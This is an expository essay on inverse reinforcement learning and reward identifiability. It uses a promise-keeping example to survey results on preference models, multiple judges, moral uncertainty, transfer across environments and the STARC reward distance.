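Choices between lotteries reveal the missing ratios without relying on mistakes. Suppose the judge must choose between a broken promise for certain and a gamble between a kept promise that earns trust and a kept promise that earns nothing. If the first woman judges gambles by their average value, she is indifferent when the chance of trust is 4/9, or about 44%. The second woman, who values a kept promise that earns trust at 4.5, needs a chance of about 89%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent preferences over lotteries fix a scale up to a positive affine transformation, and Skalse and colleagues restate this result in terms of rewards.

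| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting points; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Perfect ranking of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps; scale; in some environments, nearly everything but order |
| Perfect ranking of whole histories | At least the shaping above, scale and unreachable steps |
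| Preferences over lotteries of whole histories | The shaping above, scale and unreachable steps |

The first two rows assume a known precision. If the precision is unknown, the scale is undetermined there too. Both rows also assume that the judge's mistakes follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not carry this information.

A judge could also say which of two preferences is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by strength and notes that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings fix the scale up to a linear transformation. People find it hard to report strength directly, so the method can use the time they take to answer, on the theory that quick answers reflect strong preferences. It compares times only within similar groups of answers, such as those from one person, because some people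 answer more slowly than others. In simulations it needed 61 to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model for the same performance. But a quick moral answer, like a confident one, may show only that the case is clear, not that the preference is strong.

### Anchors

If half of a group of judges prefer one act and half prefer another, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two acts equal rewards. The acts may really be equally good, or each may divide opinion sharply. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to separate these possibilities by giving each item a normal distribution of values, with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that a judge prefers the first of two items is then

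$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ here is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. Comparisons alone cannot recover these numbers. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number.

Fang and colleagues show that two yes-or-no questions about each item remove both ambiguities. Each question asks whether the item's value reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose researchers ask in a moral survey whether keeping a costly promise is at least acceptable, which they place at 0, and whether it is admirable, which they place at 10. If 97.7% say it is acceptable and 50% say it is admirable, then 0 lies two standard deviations below the mean and 10 lies at the mean. The two thresholds give two equations, so we can solve for the mean, 10, and the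 standard deviation, 5.

The anchors alone fix the numbers, so the comparisons serve as extra data and as a check on the normal distribution. But the researchers chose 0 and 10. Had they placed "admirable" at 100, the mean would be 100 and the standard deviation 50. The method also needs judges to mean the same thing by "admirable". In their experiments on language models, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels, and therefore the scale, from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Their method consistently outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with diverging preferences, which is evidence that it is useful for training but not that it found a scale the human judges shared.

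### Judges who differ in reliability

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the common precision with a number $\alpha_k$ for each judge $k$, so that the odds depend on $\alpha_k[G(A)-G(B)]$. The number is positive for a reliable judge, zero for one who guesses, and negative for one who systematically prefers the worse option. The observer can still learn from this last kind of judge by reversing their answers.

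Suppose three judges compare the kept promise with the broken one. The first prefers the kept promise 99.33% of the time, the second 92.4% and the third 7.6%, so their log-odds are 5, 2.5 and −2.5. If the first judge's reliability is 1, the difference in value is 5 and the other two have reliabilities of 0.5 and −0.5. This one shared comparison gives the ratios between the judges' reliabilities, so the observer can put all their other judgments on one scale. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this works if chains of comparisons link all the histories, and if chains of shared comparisons between histories of unequal value link all the judges who don't merely guess. The data then determine the rewards up to an added constant and a multiplier, with the reliabilities divided by the same multiplier.

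The multiplier can also be negative. A difference of −5 and reliabilities of −1, −0.5 and 0.5 fit the same answers, but would mean that breaking the promise is better and that only the third judge recognizes this. Setting the largest absolute reliability to 1 fixes the scale but not the sign.

Hosseini and colleagues let the majority of judges determine the sign. Their program starts with every reward at zero and every judge equally trusted, so its first adjustment follows the majority. In simulations with four judges, it found the right direction in all 200 runs when three were reliable and one got things backwards, and in none of 200 when only one was reliable and the other three got things backwards. Following the majority may be reasonable when judges are grading a robot's movements. In ethics it assumes that most people are right, so the method would treat the answers of a lone abolitionist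 in a slaveholding town as backwards.

### When the judges share no scale

Reliabilities help only if all the judges are responding, well or badly, to the same reward. Suppose three judges consider how the woman should spend her Saturday. The first ranks keeping her promise above visiting a sick aunt, and visiting the aunt above working at a food bank. The second ranks the aunt first, then the food bank, then the promise. The third ranks the food bank first, then the promise, then the aunt. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer the promise to the aunt, two prefer the aunt to the food bank, and two prefer the food bank to the promise.

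Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these proportions to show why no reward can fit the pooled answers. Odds of two to one have a logarithm of about 0.69, so the reward would have to fall by 0.69 at each step, from the promise to the aunt, from the aunt to the food bank, and from the food bank back to the promise. The changes must sum to zero because the cycle ends where it began, but these falls total about 2.08. The best compromise gives all three options the same reward and predicts even odds for every comparison. Giving each option its own spread, as Fang and colleagues do, doesn't help, because under their formula the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, and the ordering of means cannot be cyclic.

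Dong and colleagues add that the problem depends on how finely the researcher describes the options. A coarse description that groups the promise and the aunt together as "personal obligations" hides the cycle, but it also hides most judges' preference for one over the other. A finer description captures that preference and exposes the disagreement. In their experiments, which used jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best. This suggests that agreement on broadly described cases in moral surveys may partly reflect the breadth of the description.

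Pooled answers can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose six judges in ten prefer keeping a promise by a margin of 3, and the other four prefer breaking it by a margin of 10. If every judge has a precision of 1, about 57% of the pooled answers favour keeping, and a single reward fitted to them would put keeping ahead by 0.29. Averaging the margins would put breaking ahead by 2.2. That average is meaningful only if one judge's 3 is in the same units as another's 10. Giving every judge the same precision assumes this, but a judge who seems to care a great deal may just answer more consistently.

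### The stakes of rival theories

Being unsure which moral theory is true raises the same difficulty. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent who divides her belief among several theories. Each theory assigns a number to each option's choiceworthiness, and the obvious proposal is to weight these numbers by her confidence in each theory and choose the option with the highest sum.

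Suppose the woman who made a promise to a dying man had promised to spend his savings on a statue, and that she could secretly give the money to a hospital instead. She is 70% confident in the fidelity theory, on which keeping her word is worth 5 and breaking it 0. She is 30% confident in a welfare theory, on which giving to the hospital is worth 10 and building the statue 0. Keeping the promise scores 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and breaking it scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she should keep it. Doubling every number in the welfare theory doesn't change its verdict in any case or its preference between any two lotteries, but breaking the promise now scores 6, so she should break it.

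Even a complete record of a moral theory's verdicts, including those on lotteries, fixes its numbers only up to a positive affine transformation. Suppose someone is unsure which theory is right and averages the theories' numbers, weighted by her confidence in each. Adding a constant to one theory's numbers doesn't affect her decision, because it raises every option equally. Multiplying them by a positive constant can change it, and no verdict determines the multiplier. A person's mistakes can supply a unit if they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but a theory's verdicts contain no such mistakes.

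Ecoffet and Lehman report a proposal by the philosophers William MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt to rescale the theories so that their numbers have equal variance across the options. If the woman rescales over this one decision, each theory prefers its favourite by the same amount, and the one she is more confident in wins. Ecoffet and Lehman instead average the variance over all the situations an agent meets. Suppose the statue is one of ten equally common decisions, the fidelity theory has a margin of 5 in all of them, and the welfare theory is indifferent in the other nine. The welfare theory's influence is then concentrated on the statue, where it outweighs the fidelity theory by about 0.95 to 0.7, so she should break her promise.

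The rule is meant to be fair by making a theory's influence depend on its credibility and not on its units. But it doesn't measure what is at stake, so a theory on which almost nothing matters gets the same variance as one on which a great deal does. The woman's answer about the statue can also change because her other nine decisions change. She could instead set the scales by an anchor, for example by treating a particular murder as equally grave under both theories. That would settle the multiplier, but neither theory contains that judgment, so she would need her own reason for making it.

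## More situations or fewer hypotheses

An observer who can't ask the woman for comparisons can narrow down what she values in two other ways. One is to watch her in changed circumstances, assuming her values stay the same. The other is to decide in advance what sort of thing she could value and consider only rewards of that sort.

Changed circumstances help because the outcome reward for trust comes later, while the act reward for keeping a promise comes at once. If the woman becomes less patient and her discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the value of keeping her promise drops from 9 to 3 under the outcome reward but stays at 9 under the act reward. With a precision of 1, the log odds that she keeps her promise equal the difference in value between keeping and breaking it. The last row of the table covers a secret promise, where her friend goes on trusting her whatever she does.

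| Situation | Log-odds of keeping, outcome reward | Log-odds of keeping, act reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 5 (keeps 99.3%) | 5 (keeps 99.3%) |
| Discount factor 0.3 | −1 (keeps 26.9%) | 5 (keeps 99.3%) |
| Discount factor 0.9, secret promise | −4 (keeps 1.8%) | 5 (keeps 99.3%) |

An observer can't easily change someone's patience, but a change in the world can have the same effect. If her patience stays the same but her friend has a two-in-three chance of emigrating before the trust becomes useful, the trust counts for 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 of its value, which gives the numbers in the second row.

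Let $t$ be the value of trust, meaning the reward for leaving "trust kept" minus the reward for leaving "trust lost". Let $c$ be the reward for keeping minus the reward for breaking. The log-odds are $c+\gamma t$, so the woman with the outcome reward gives the observer two equations:

$$c+0.9\,t=5,\qquad c+0.3\,t=-1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.6\,t=6$, so trust is worth 10 to her and $c$ is −4. For the woman with the act reward, both right-hand sides are 5, so trust is worth nothing and $c$ is 5.

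The observer now knows $c$ but not the two rewards that make it up. A $c$ of −4 fits a woman who gets 0 for keeping her word and 4 for a free afternoon, but also one who gets 6 for keeping her word and 10 for the afternoon. So even after learning that trust is worth 10 to her, the observer can't conclude that she gives no weight to the act itself without separate evidence about how much she likes free afternoons.

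### When two situations are enough

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for agents with an entropy bonus. In a single environment, the policy determines the reward except for one free value per state. Now suppose the observer sees policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in two environments that share a reward function. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

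$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(S')]-V_1(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(S')]+V_2(s).$$

The observer knows the left-hand side. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations for only $2n$ unknown state values, which is usually enough. If the environments differ sufficiently, the observer can either find the reward, up to a constant added to every step that no choice can reveal, or discover that no single reward explains both policies.

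According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not different enough for the observer to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward. In the promise example, adding 100 to the rewards for both keeping and breaking the promise is such a change. It is equivalent to a potential of −100 on "promise due", and because she never returns to that state, the effect is the same at any discount factor.

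Cao and colleagues state their condition as a claim about every possible pair of functions on states, which is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. They write the equations as a matrix with one column for each unknown state value, $2n$ in all, and compute its rank, which is the number of equations that tell the observer something new. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

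$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1,$$

where $P^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The missing 1 is the harmless constant.

The promise example has four states, counting the terminal one, so the rank would have to be 7 for the observer to recover the whole reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 it is 5. The shortfall of two matches the two things the observer still can't find out, namely whether being faced with a promise is pleasant or unpleasant overall, and whether the time after it is. If leaving "trust kept" gave the woman 0 and leaving "trust lost" gave her −10, she would act just as she does now. A pair of situations can fail the rank condition and still distinguish two particular hypotheses, as this pair does.

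When the two environments differ only in discount factor, the test is simpler. The differences between one action's transition matrix and those of the other actions, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank $n-1$. In the promise example the rank is 1, because only one state offers a choice that changes what happens next. Environments in which the choice of action matters in every state do much better. Rolland and colleagues generated random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and in all 100 trials the rank in the general test was 35, the highest possible.

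Passing the test is not enough in practice if the situations are too alike. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the observer divides the difference in log-odds by 0.6 to get the value of trust. With 0.9 and 0.8, the divisor is 0.1. An error of 0.5 in one of the log-odds, which is easy to make even after a thousand promises, shifts the estimate of trust by 0.8 in the first case and by 5 in the second. Errors in the transition function can be worse, because the rank of a matrix can jump when its entries change slightly, so an observer may find full rank when the true matrix has lower rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which requires the estimated matrix to be further from any lower-rank matrix than the known error could explain.

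Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the environment contains an exogenous variable, meaning one the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If the woman gets an extra 3 on every sunny day, she gets it whether or not she keeps her promise. Changing the climate doesn't help, since she still can't affect the sunshine. An observer can learn that she would rather help a friend move house on a dry day, because the weather then affects what an action is worth, but can't learn how much she enjoys the sun itself.

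The results also assume that the reward is the same in both situations. Suppose the observer watches a patient woman with the outcome reward and an impatient one with the act reward, and assumes they have the same values. Both have log-odds of 5, so the observer concludes that neither cares about trust. The two equations have a solution, so the observer has no sign that this conclusion is wrong about the patient woman. A third situation, in which the promise is secret, would expose the mistake because she would nearly always break it. The observer must also know how patient each woman is. If the observer takes a woman's discount factor to be 0.6 when it is 0.3, trust seems to be worth 20 instead of 10.

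### Choosing the situations

The woman's slips made this easier, because each rate of keeping gives a number. A perfect chooser gives only a yes or a no, so one more situation usually isn't enough. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an experimenter could learn about a perfect chooser by designing the situations herself, assuming that reward depends only on the state.

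Amin and Singh first set aside differences that no experiment could detect. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For rewards on states, this happens exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other. They call the resulting uncertainty representational and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. More experiments can remove the remaining uncertainty, which they call experimental. The zero reward fits any behaviour in any number of environments, so their algorithm only has to be correct about agents that care about something.

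An experimenter who can set any transition probabilities starts by pairing off the states. In each pair, the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to the other state, and its choice shows which state it prefers. Repeating these comparisons as a knockout tournament finds the best and worst states. In every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay put or take a gamble that leads to the worst state forever with probability $p$ and the best state forever with probability $1-p$.

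Suppose the worst state, "trust lost", is worth 0, the best, "trust kept", is worth 10, and a third, a quiet life alone, is worth 4. The agent can stay in the quiet life or take a gamble that loses trust with probability $p$ and keeps it otherwise. At $p=0.5$ the gamble is worth 5, so she takes it. At 0.75 it is worth 2.5 and at 0.625 it is worth 3.75, so she stays both times. Each choice halves the range that contains her break-even probability, which is 0.6, so a quiet life lies four-tenths of the way from the worst state to the best. Ten rounds determine this figure to within a thousandth. One environment can offer a different gamble in every state, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring preferences by lotteries, except that the lotteries are built into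 the environment instead of posed as questions.

Real experimenters have less power. In another of Amin and Singh's examples, the experimenter can only put up walls in a maze. An agent who always takes the shortest path to a square X may care only about X, or may also like a square Y that she passes on the way. When the experimenter rearranges the walls so that Y is 4 steps away and X is 11, she goes to Y and stays there. If her discount factor is 0.9 and the other squares are worth nothing, Y must be worth at least $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of what X is worth.

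Amin and Singh suggest choosing, each time, the maze whose least informative result would still rule out the most candidate rewards. They prove that this greedy rule does almost as well as the best possible plan with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They also show why one maze isn't enough. They tried Ng and Russell's margin heuristic on 100 random mazes with various penalties, using a 10 by 10 grid with a best square worth 10, five others worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best combination of maze and penalty misjudged some square by more than 5.

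### Learning from corrections

Often the situations arise without anyone designing them. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that acts for a person in one task after another. In each task, the person's reward is the sum of a known part, such as getting coffee or parking a car, and an unknown part that is the same in every task. Their examples of the unknown part include health, financial well-being and "not violating moral and legal principles". When the program's plan falls short of the best one by more than some tolerance $\epsilon$, she shows it what she would have done.

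The known part of the reward provides a unit of measurement. If a neighbour offers the woman a payment to break her promise, she refuses until the payment exceeds 5, so her choices reveal her margin even if she never slips. Amin and colleagues prove that two unknown rewards lead to the same choices in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. When the program can choose the payments, it can find the reward quickly with a search like the one over gambles.

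Payments alone can't separate the outcome reward from the act reward, though, because both women hold out until the payment reaches exactly 5. Amin and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on states, which excludes the act reward. But they point out that no payment will reveal a change to the reward that adds the same total to every course of action in a fixed environment. Potential shaping is such a change once rewards can also depend on actions.

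When the tasks come in an arbitrary order, the program keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every reward it still considers possible. It acts as if the centre were correct. A correction shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the program discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Each correction shrinks the volume by a minimum factor, and the rewards very close to the true one always survive, so the corrections must eventually stop. With $d$ unknown numbers between −1 and 1, the program makes at most

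$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes. That is 101 for three unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, but about 121,000 for a hundred. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d$ in the worst case.

A program can stop making mistakes without having learned what the person values. If the woman's affairs involve only ordinary promises, a program that has learned the act reward will never need correcting, even if she cares only about trust. It will be wrong the first time a promise is secret. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could make the program err, it has identified the reward to within the tolerance. But a program that doesn't choose its own tasks can't ensure that it reaches that point.

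They also argue that if the program acts badly and the person doesn't notice, it is reasonable not to count that as a mistake. This may be acceptable for parking a car, but it is much less acceptable for moral principles, since the people who most need correcting often see nothing wrong.

### Ruling out rewards in advance

When researchers can't observe new situations, they often restrict the kinds of reward they consider. The mildest restriction is to assume that values don't change over time. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result of Kim and colleagues, show that this can be enough when the agent has a known deadline. Suppose the woman makes and keeps promises until a last day that everyone knows about. As that day approaches, she has less time left to benefit from trust, so her one life contains several different situations. On the last day she has no time left to benefit, so her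 log-odds are $c$, just as with a secret promise.

The observer also needs the woman to be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her actions must differ enough in where they lead. If her life alternated between weekdays and weekends, adding 9 to the reward for every weekday and subtracting 10 for every weekend would not change her behavior, because the discount makes the two cancel. The conclusion is also false if her values change. If she has cared only about trust and comes, at the end, to care about her word for its own sake, the observer will wrongly conclude that she always cared about it that way.

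A more common restriction is that reward depends only on the state. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) favours it, arguing that such rewards are more likely to predict what an agent would do if the environment changed. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which the observer can then find the reward up to a constant. When each action leads to a definite next state, the condition is that chains of links join all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the same condition as the one for two discount factors in a single environment.

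In the promise example only "trust kept" and "trust lost" are linked, so the observer can learn only the difference between the rewards of those two states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and log-odds of 5 for keeping a promise, a state-only reward requires that difference to be 5/0.9 ≈ 5.56. This is wrong for both women, since trust is worth 10 to one and nothing to the other. The error leads to wrong predictions when the discount factor changes. At 0.3, the inferred reward gives log-odds of 1.67, or about 84% of promises kept, but one woman keeps 27% and the other 99%.

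Cao and colleagues also give a test of whether any state-only reward fits a policy. In this example, a policy observed in only one situation always passes, because there is one equation and one unknown difference. Observing the woman with the outcome reward at both discount factors does show that the restriction to state-only rewards is false. Her conduct implies a difference of 5.56 in one situation and −3.33 in the other, so no reward on these states fits both.

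State-only rewards are also sensitive to small errors about the world. Suppose keeping a promise raises the chance of being trusted from 50% to 51%, but an observer thinks it lowers the chance to 49%. If reward depends only on states, the observer must conclude that a woman who always keeps her promises prefers not to be trusted. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the estimated set of state-only rewards stays at a distance of at least 1 from the true set, although rewards range only from −1 to 1.

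Another approach is to list the features that might matter and infer only their weights. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank condition to this case and apply it to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's productivity is exogenous, meaning its investment doesn't affect it, so two environments can't identify an unrestricted reward. The rank is 552, but it would need to be 799. If the reward must be a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the data determine the weights exactly, without the usual ambiguity of an additive constant.

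The list has to be right, however. Suppose an observer believes that only trust and free afternoons could matter to the woman, and sees her conduct at both discount factors. If she has the outcome reward, the observer correctly gets 10 for trust and 4 for the afternoon. If she has the act reward, the observer still gets a unique answer, but the wrong one: 0 for trust and −5 for the afternoon. Because the list omits keeping one's word, the observer can explain why she passes up free afternoons only by concluding that she dislikes them. The observer would then expect her to avoid a free afternoon even when she has made no promise.

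Researchers who don't want to commit to a list sometimes prefer the simplest reward that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study agents whose rewards may change at any time, and look for the reward that changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behavior in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes. Their other method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance.

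Both methods choose among the rewards that fit, but neither guarantees that the choice is true. Suppose a woman who kept promises for the sake of trust gradually comes to keep them for their own sake, and her margin is 5 throughout. The explanation with the fewest changes in her reward has none, although her reward did change. Simplicity may not even produce a single answer. At a discount factor of 0.9, the conduct of both women fits four rewards, each zero except for one value: 5 for keeping, −5 for breaking, 5.56 for leaving "trust kept", or −5.56 for leaving "trust lost". These are equally simple, and neither woman has any of them. Simplicity helps even less when the observer doesn't know how rational the woman is.

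### Cases that separate principles

Moral philosophers also change the situation to find out what matters. In a thought experiment, they can stipulate that nobody will ever learn of a broken promise, which gives them as much control over the transition function as Amin and Singh's experimenter has. But a new case helps only if the competing theories give different verdicts on it. The trust theory and the fidelity theory give the same verdicts on the ordinary Saturday, the emergency and the case with no promise, and a thousand more cases like these would not help us choose between them. Separating them requires a case like the promise to the dying man, where breaking one's word does not damage trust.

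A stipulation also works only if the person judging believes it. Suppose a woman who cares only about trust is told that a promise is secret, but still feels there is an even chance of discovery if she breaks it. Keeping it then has a margin of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 0.5. An observer who assumes there is no chance of discovery, and knows that breaking the promise is worth 4 to her, will conclude that she values the act of keeping it at 4.5 and trust at 5. She will seem to care about keeping her word for its own sake when she is only afraid of being found out. Many intuitions about secret wrongs could arise this way, which is one reason consequentialists distrust them.

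Even well-chosen cases can distinguish between principles only if the same values govern all of them. A person may think that promises to friends matter because of trust, and that deathbed promises matter because of fidelity to the dying. A philosopher who assumes she has one principle for all promises will conclude from her verdicts that the principle is fidelity, and will misdescribe her view of promises to friends. Moral particularists doubt that any fixed list of considerations counts the same way in every case. If they are right, a verdict in one case is poor evidence of what matters in another.

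A philosopher can avoid this problem by describing the cases more finely, so that "a promise to a friend" and "a promise to a dying man" count as different things to care about. The judge then has the same values in every case, but only because each case involves its own things to value, so the philosopher learns nothing by comparing them. Redescribing the slices of cake made the polite guest's choices fit a single ranking in the same way.

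Parfit's three theories raise a different problem, because he argues that they share their principles, so no case could separate them. Amin and Singh say that behaviourally equivalent rewards are not really different, so they would presumably call the difference between the theories representational. Their view is hard to dispute when rewards differ only in units, like dollars and cents. But the Kantian and the consequentialist disagree about why it is wrong to break a promise, which isn't obviously a matter of units. Calling this disagreement superficial because no choice depends on it would settle Dreier's dispute with Baumann in Dreier's favour by definition.

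## Applying an inferred reward in new situations

Two reward functions may predict the same past choices for a person but a different next choice if her circumstances change. Researchers call it transfer when someone infers a reward in one environment and uses it to decide what to do in another. Economists relied on transfer when they forecast the effects of new car taxes in Denmark.

Suppose a program has watched the woman with the promise and now has to act on her behalf. If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter whether the program has learned the outcome reward or the act reward, because keeping the promise is worth 9 and breaking it is worth 4 under both. But if her friend has become forgetful, a kept promise might preserve trust only 30% of the time. Under the outcome reward, keeping the promise is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7, which is less than 4, so the program should break it.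 Under the act reward, keeping it is still worth 9. The best action also differs between the two rewards if a kept promise always preserves trust but the program uses a discount factor of 0.3.

| Situation | Keep, outcome reward | Keep, outcome reward after shaping | Keep, act reward | Break, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Trust follows 30% of the time | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9 | 4 |
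| Discount factor 0.3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The shaped reward in the table gives 9 when the woman wins her friend's trust and nothing when she later enjoys it. It agrees with the outcome reward when the chance of trust changes, because shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition function. The act reward differs from it by a next-state redistribution, which gives 9 for keeping a promise and losing trust anyway. That never happened in the original world, but it now happens seven times in ten, which accounts for the gap of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 between 2.7 and 9.

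When the discount factor changes, the shaped reward agrees with the act reward instead. Shaping replaced a reward of 10 with a reward of 9 one step earlier, which has the same value at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.3, the equivalent earlier reward would be 3, so the shaped reward makes keeping the promise worth 6 too much.

### Any change removes the guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are general. Rewards that differ only by next-state redistribution produce the same behaviour, whether choices are perfect, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy. If the transition function changes, even in a single state, some rewards that produce the same behaviour in the old environment have different optimal policies in the new one.

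The corresponding theorem for potential shaping applies to any change in the discount factor, provided that in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next. Otherwise, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor makes no difference to what she should do.

A single action shows why the result about transition functions holds. Because the action's old and new next-state probabilities differ but both sum to 1, we can always choose a reward adjustment for each next state so that the adjustments average to zero under the old probabilities but not under the new ones. Adding them to the reward changes nothing the observer has seen, but it makes the action better or worse in the new environment. Scaling up the adjustments makes this effect as large as we like.

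Suppose trust now follows a kept promise 99% of the time instead of always, and the act reward changes in one entry: keeping a promise and losing trust anyway gives −1,000 instead of 9. Keeping is now worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −1.09, so breaking is better. The woman would have behaved the same with either number before, because keeping a promise never lost trust.

A potential can do the same when the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89. Giving "trust kept" a potential of −1,000 changes the outcome reward to −900 for keeping the promise and 1,010 for leaving "trust kept". The total is still 9 at the old discount factor, but it is −900 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.1 at the new one. A potential of $X$ on the next state changes the value of going there by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$, which can be large even when the discount factors are close, if $X$ is large enough in magnitude.

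Skalse and Abate illustrate the first theorem with an agent who can move up, down, left or right on a grid. While the observer watches, the floor is slippery, so an agent who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward gives 3 for a straight step right, −3 for a straight step left and 0 for any other step. Another gives −3 for a straight step right and 3 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry floor, where nobody slips, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

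### How far apart the fitting rewards are

Two rewards could have different optimal policies and still be nearly as good as each other, so Skalse and Abate also need a measure of how much they differ. The size of the difference between them would be misleading, because doubling a reward can produce a large difference without changing any preference, and two tiny rewards can be close together but imply opposite preferences.

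Their solution is a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. Write $\lVert R\rVert$ for the size of a reward, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution, let $c(R)$ be the smallest. The standard version of the distance scales both of these forms to size 1 and takes half the distance between them:

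$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

If $c(R)$ is zero, which means all policies are equally good, it stays zero. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

The two women who disagree about cancelling on a friend fall in between. Their totals for helping, cancelling and not turning up, treated as immediate rewards, are 9, 6 and 4 for the first woman and 9, 2 and 4 for the second. Subtracting each woman's average gives the smallest equivalent reward here, which is 2.67, −0.33 and −2.33 for the first and 4, −3 and −1 for the second. After scaling, the distance between them is about 0.34.

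This distance limits the harm that a mistaken reward can do. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ earns under $R_1$. Suppose a program switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ is at least as good under $R_2$. If $R_1$ is the true reward, the loss satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,d(R_1,R_2)\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big),$$

where the constant $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, on the loss from the worst such switch. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the worst loss to be small. Any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

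The worst switch for the two women is from a policy of helping two times in seven and cancelling the other five to a policy of never turning up. Both policies are worth 4 to the second woman, so a program with her reward has no reason to avoid the switch. The first woman's total falls from about 6.86 to 4, a loss equal to 57% of the gap between her best and worst options.

By this measure, the ambiguity after a change is as large as possible, because the rewards that fit any observed policy include pairs whose distance in the new environment is as close to 1 as we like. This holds for any change in the transition function, and for any change in the discount factor where actions affect what happens next. In the promise example, which has only two options to rank, the outcome reward and the act reward are at distance 0 in the original world and distance 1 when trust follows only 30% of the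 time.

### Worst cases and likely cases

These theorems rule out a guarantee of transfer, but they do not show that transfer usually fails. The outcome reward favours keeping the promise as long as trust follows more than 44% of the time, so it favours the same choice as the act reward even after quite a large change in how often trust follows. We needed a reward of −1,000, for a woman whose margin is 5, to reverse the best choice after a change of one percentage point.

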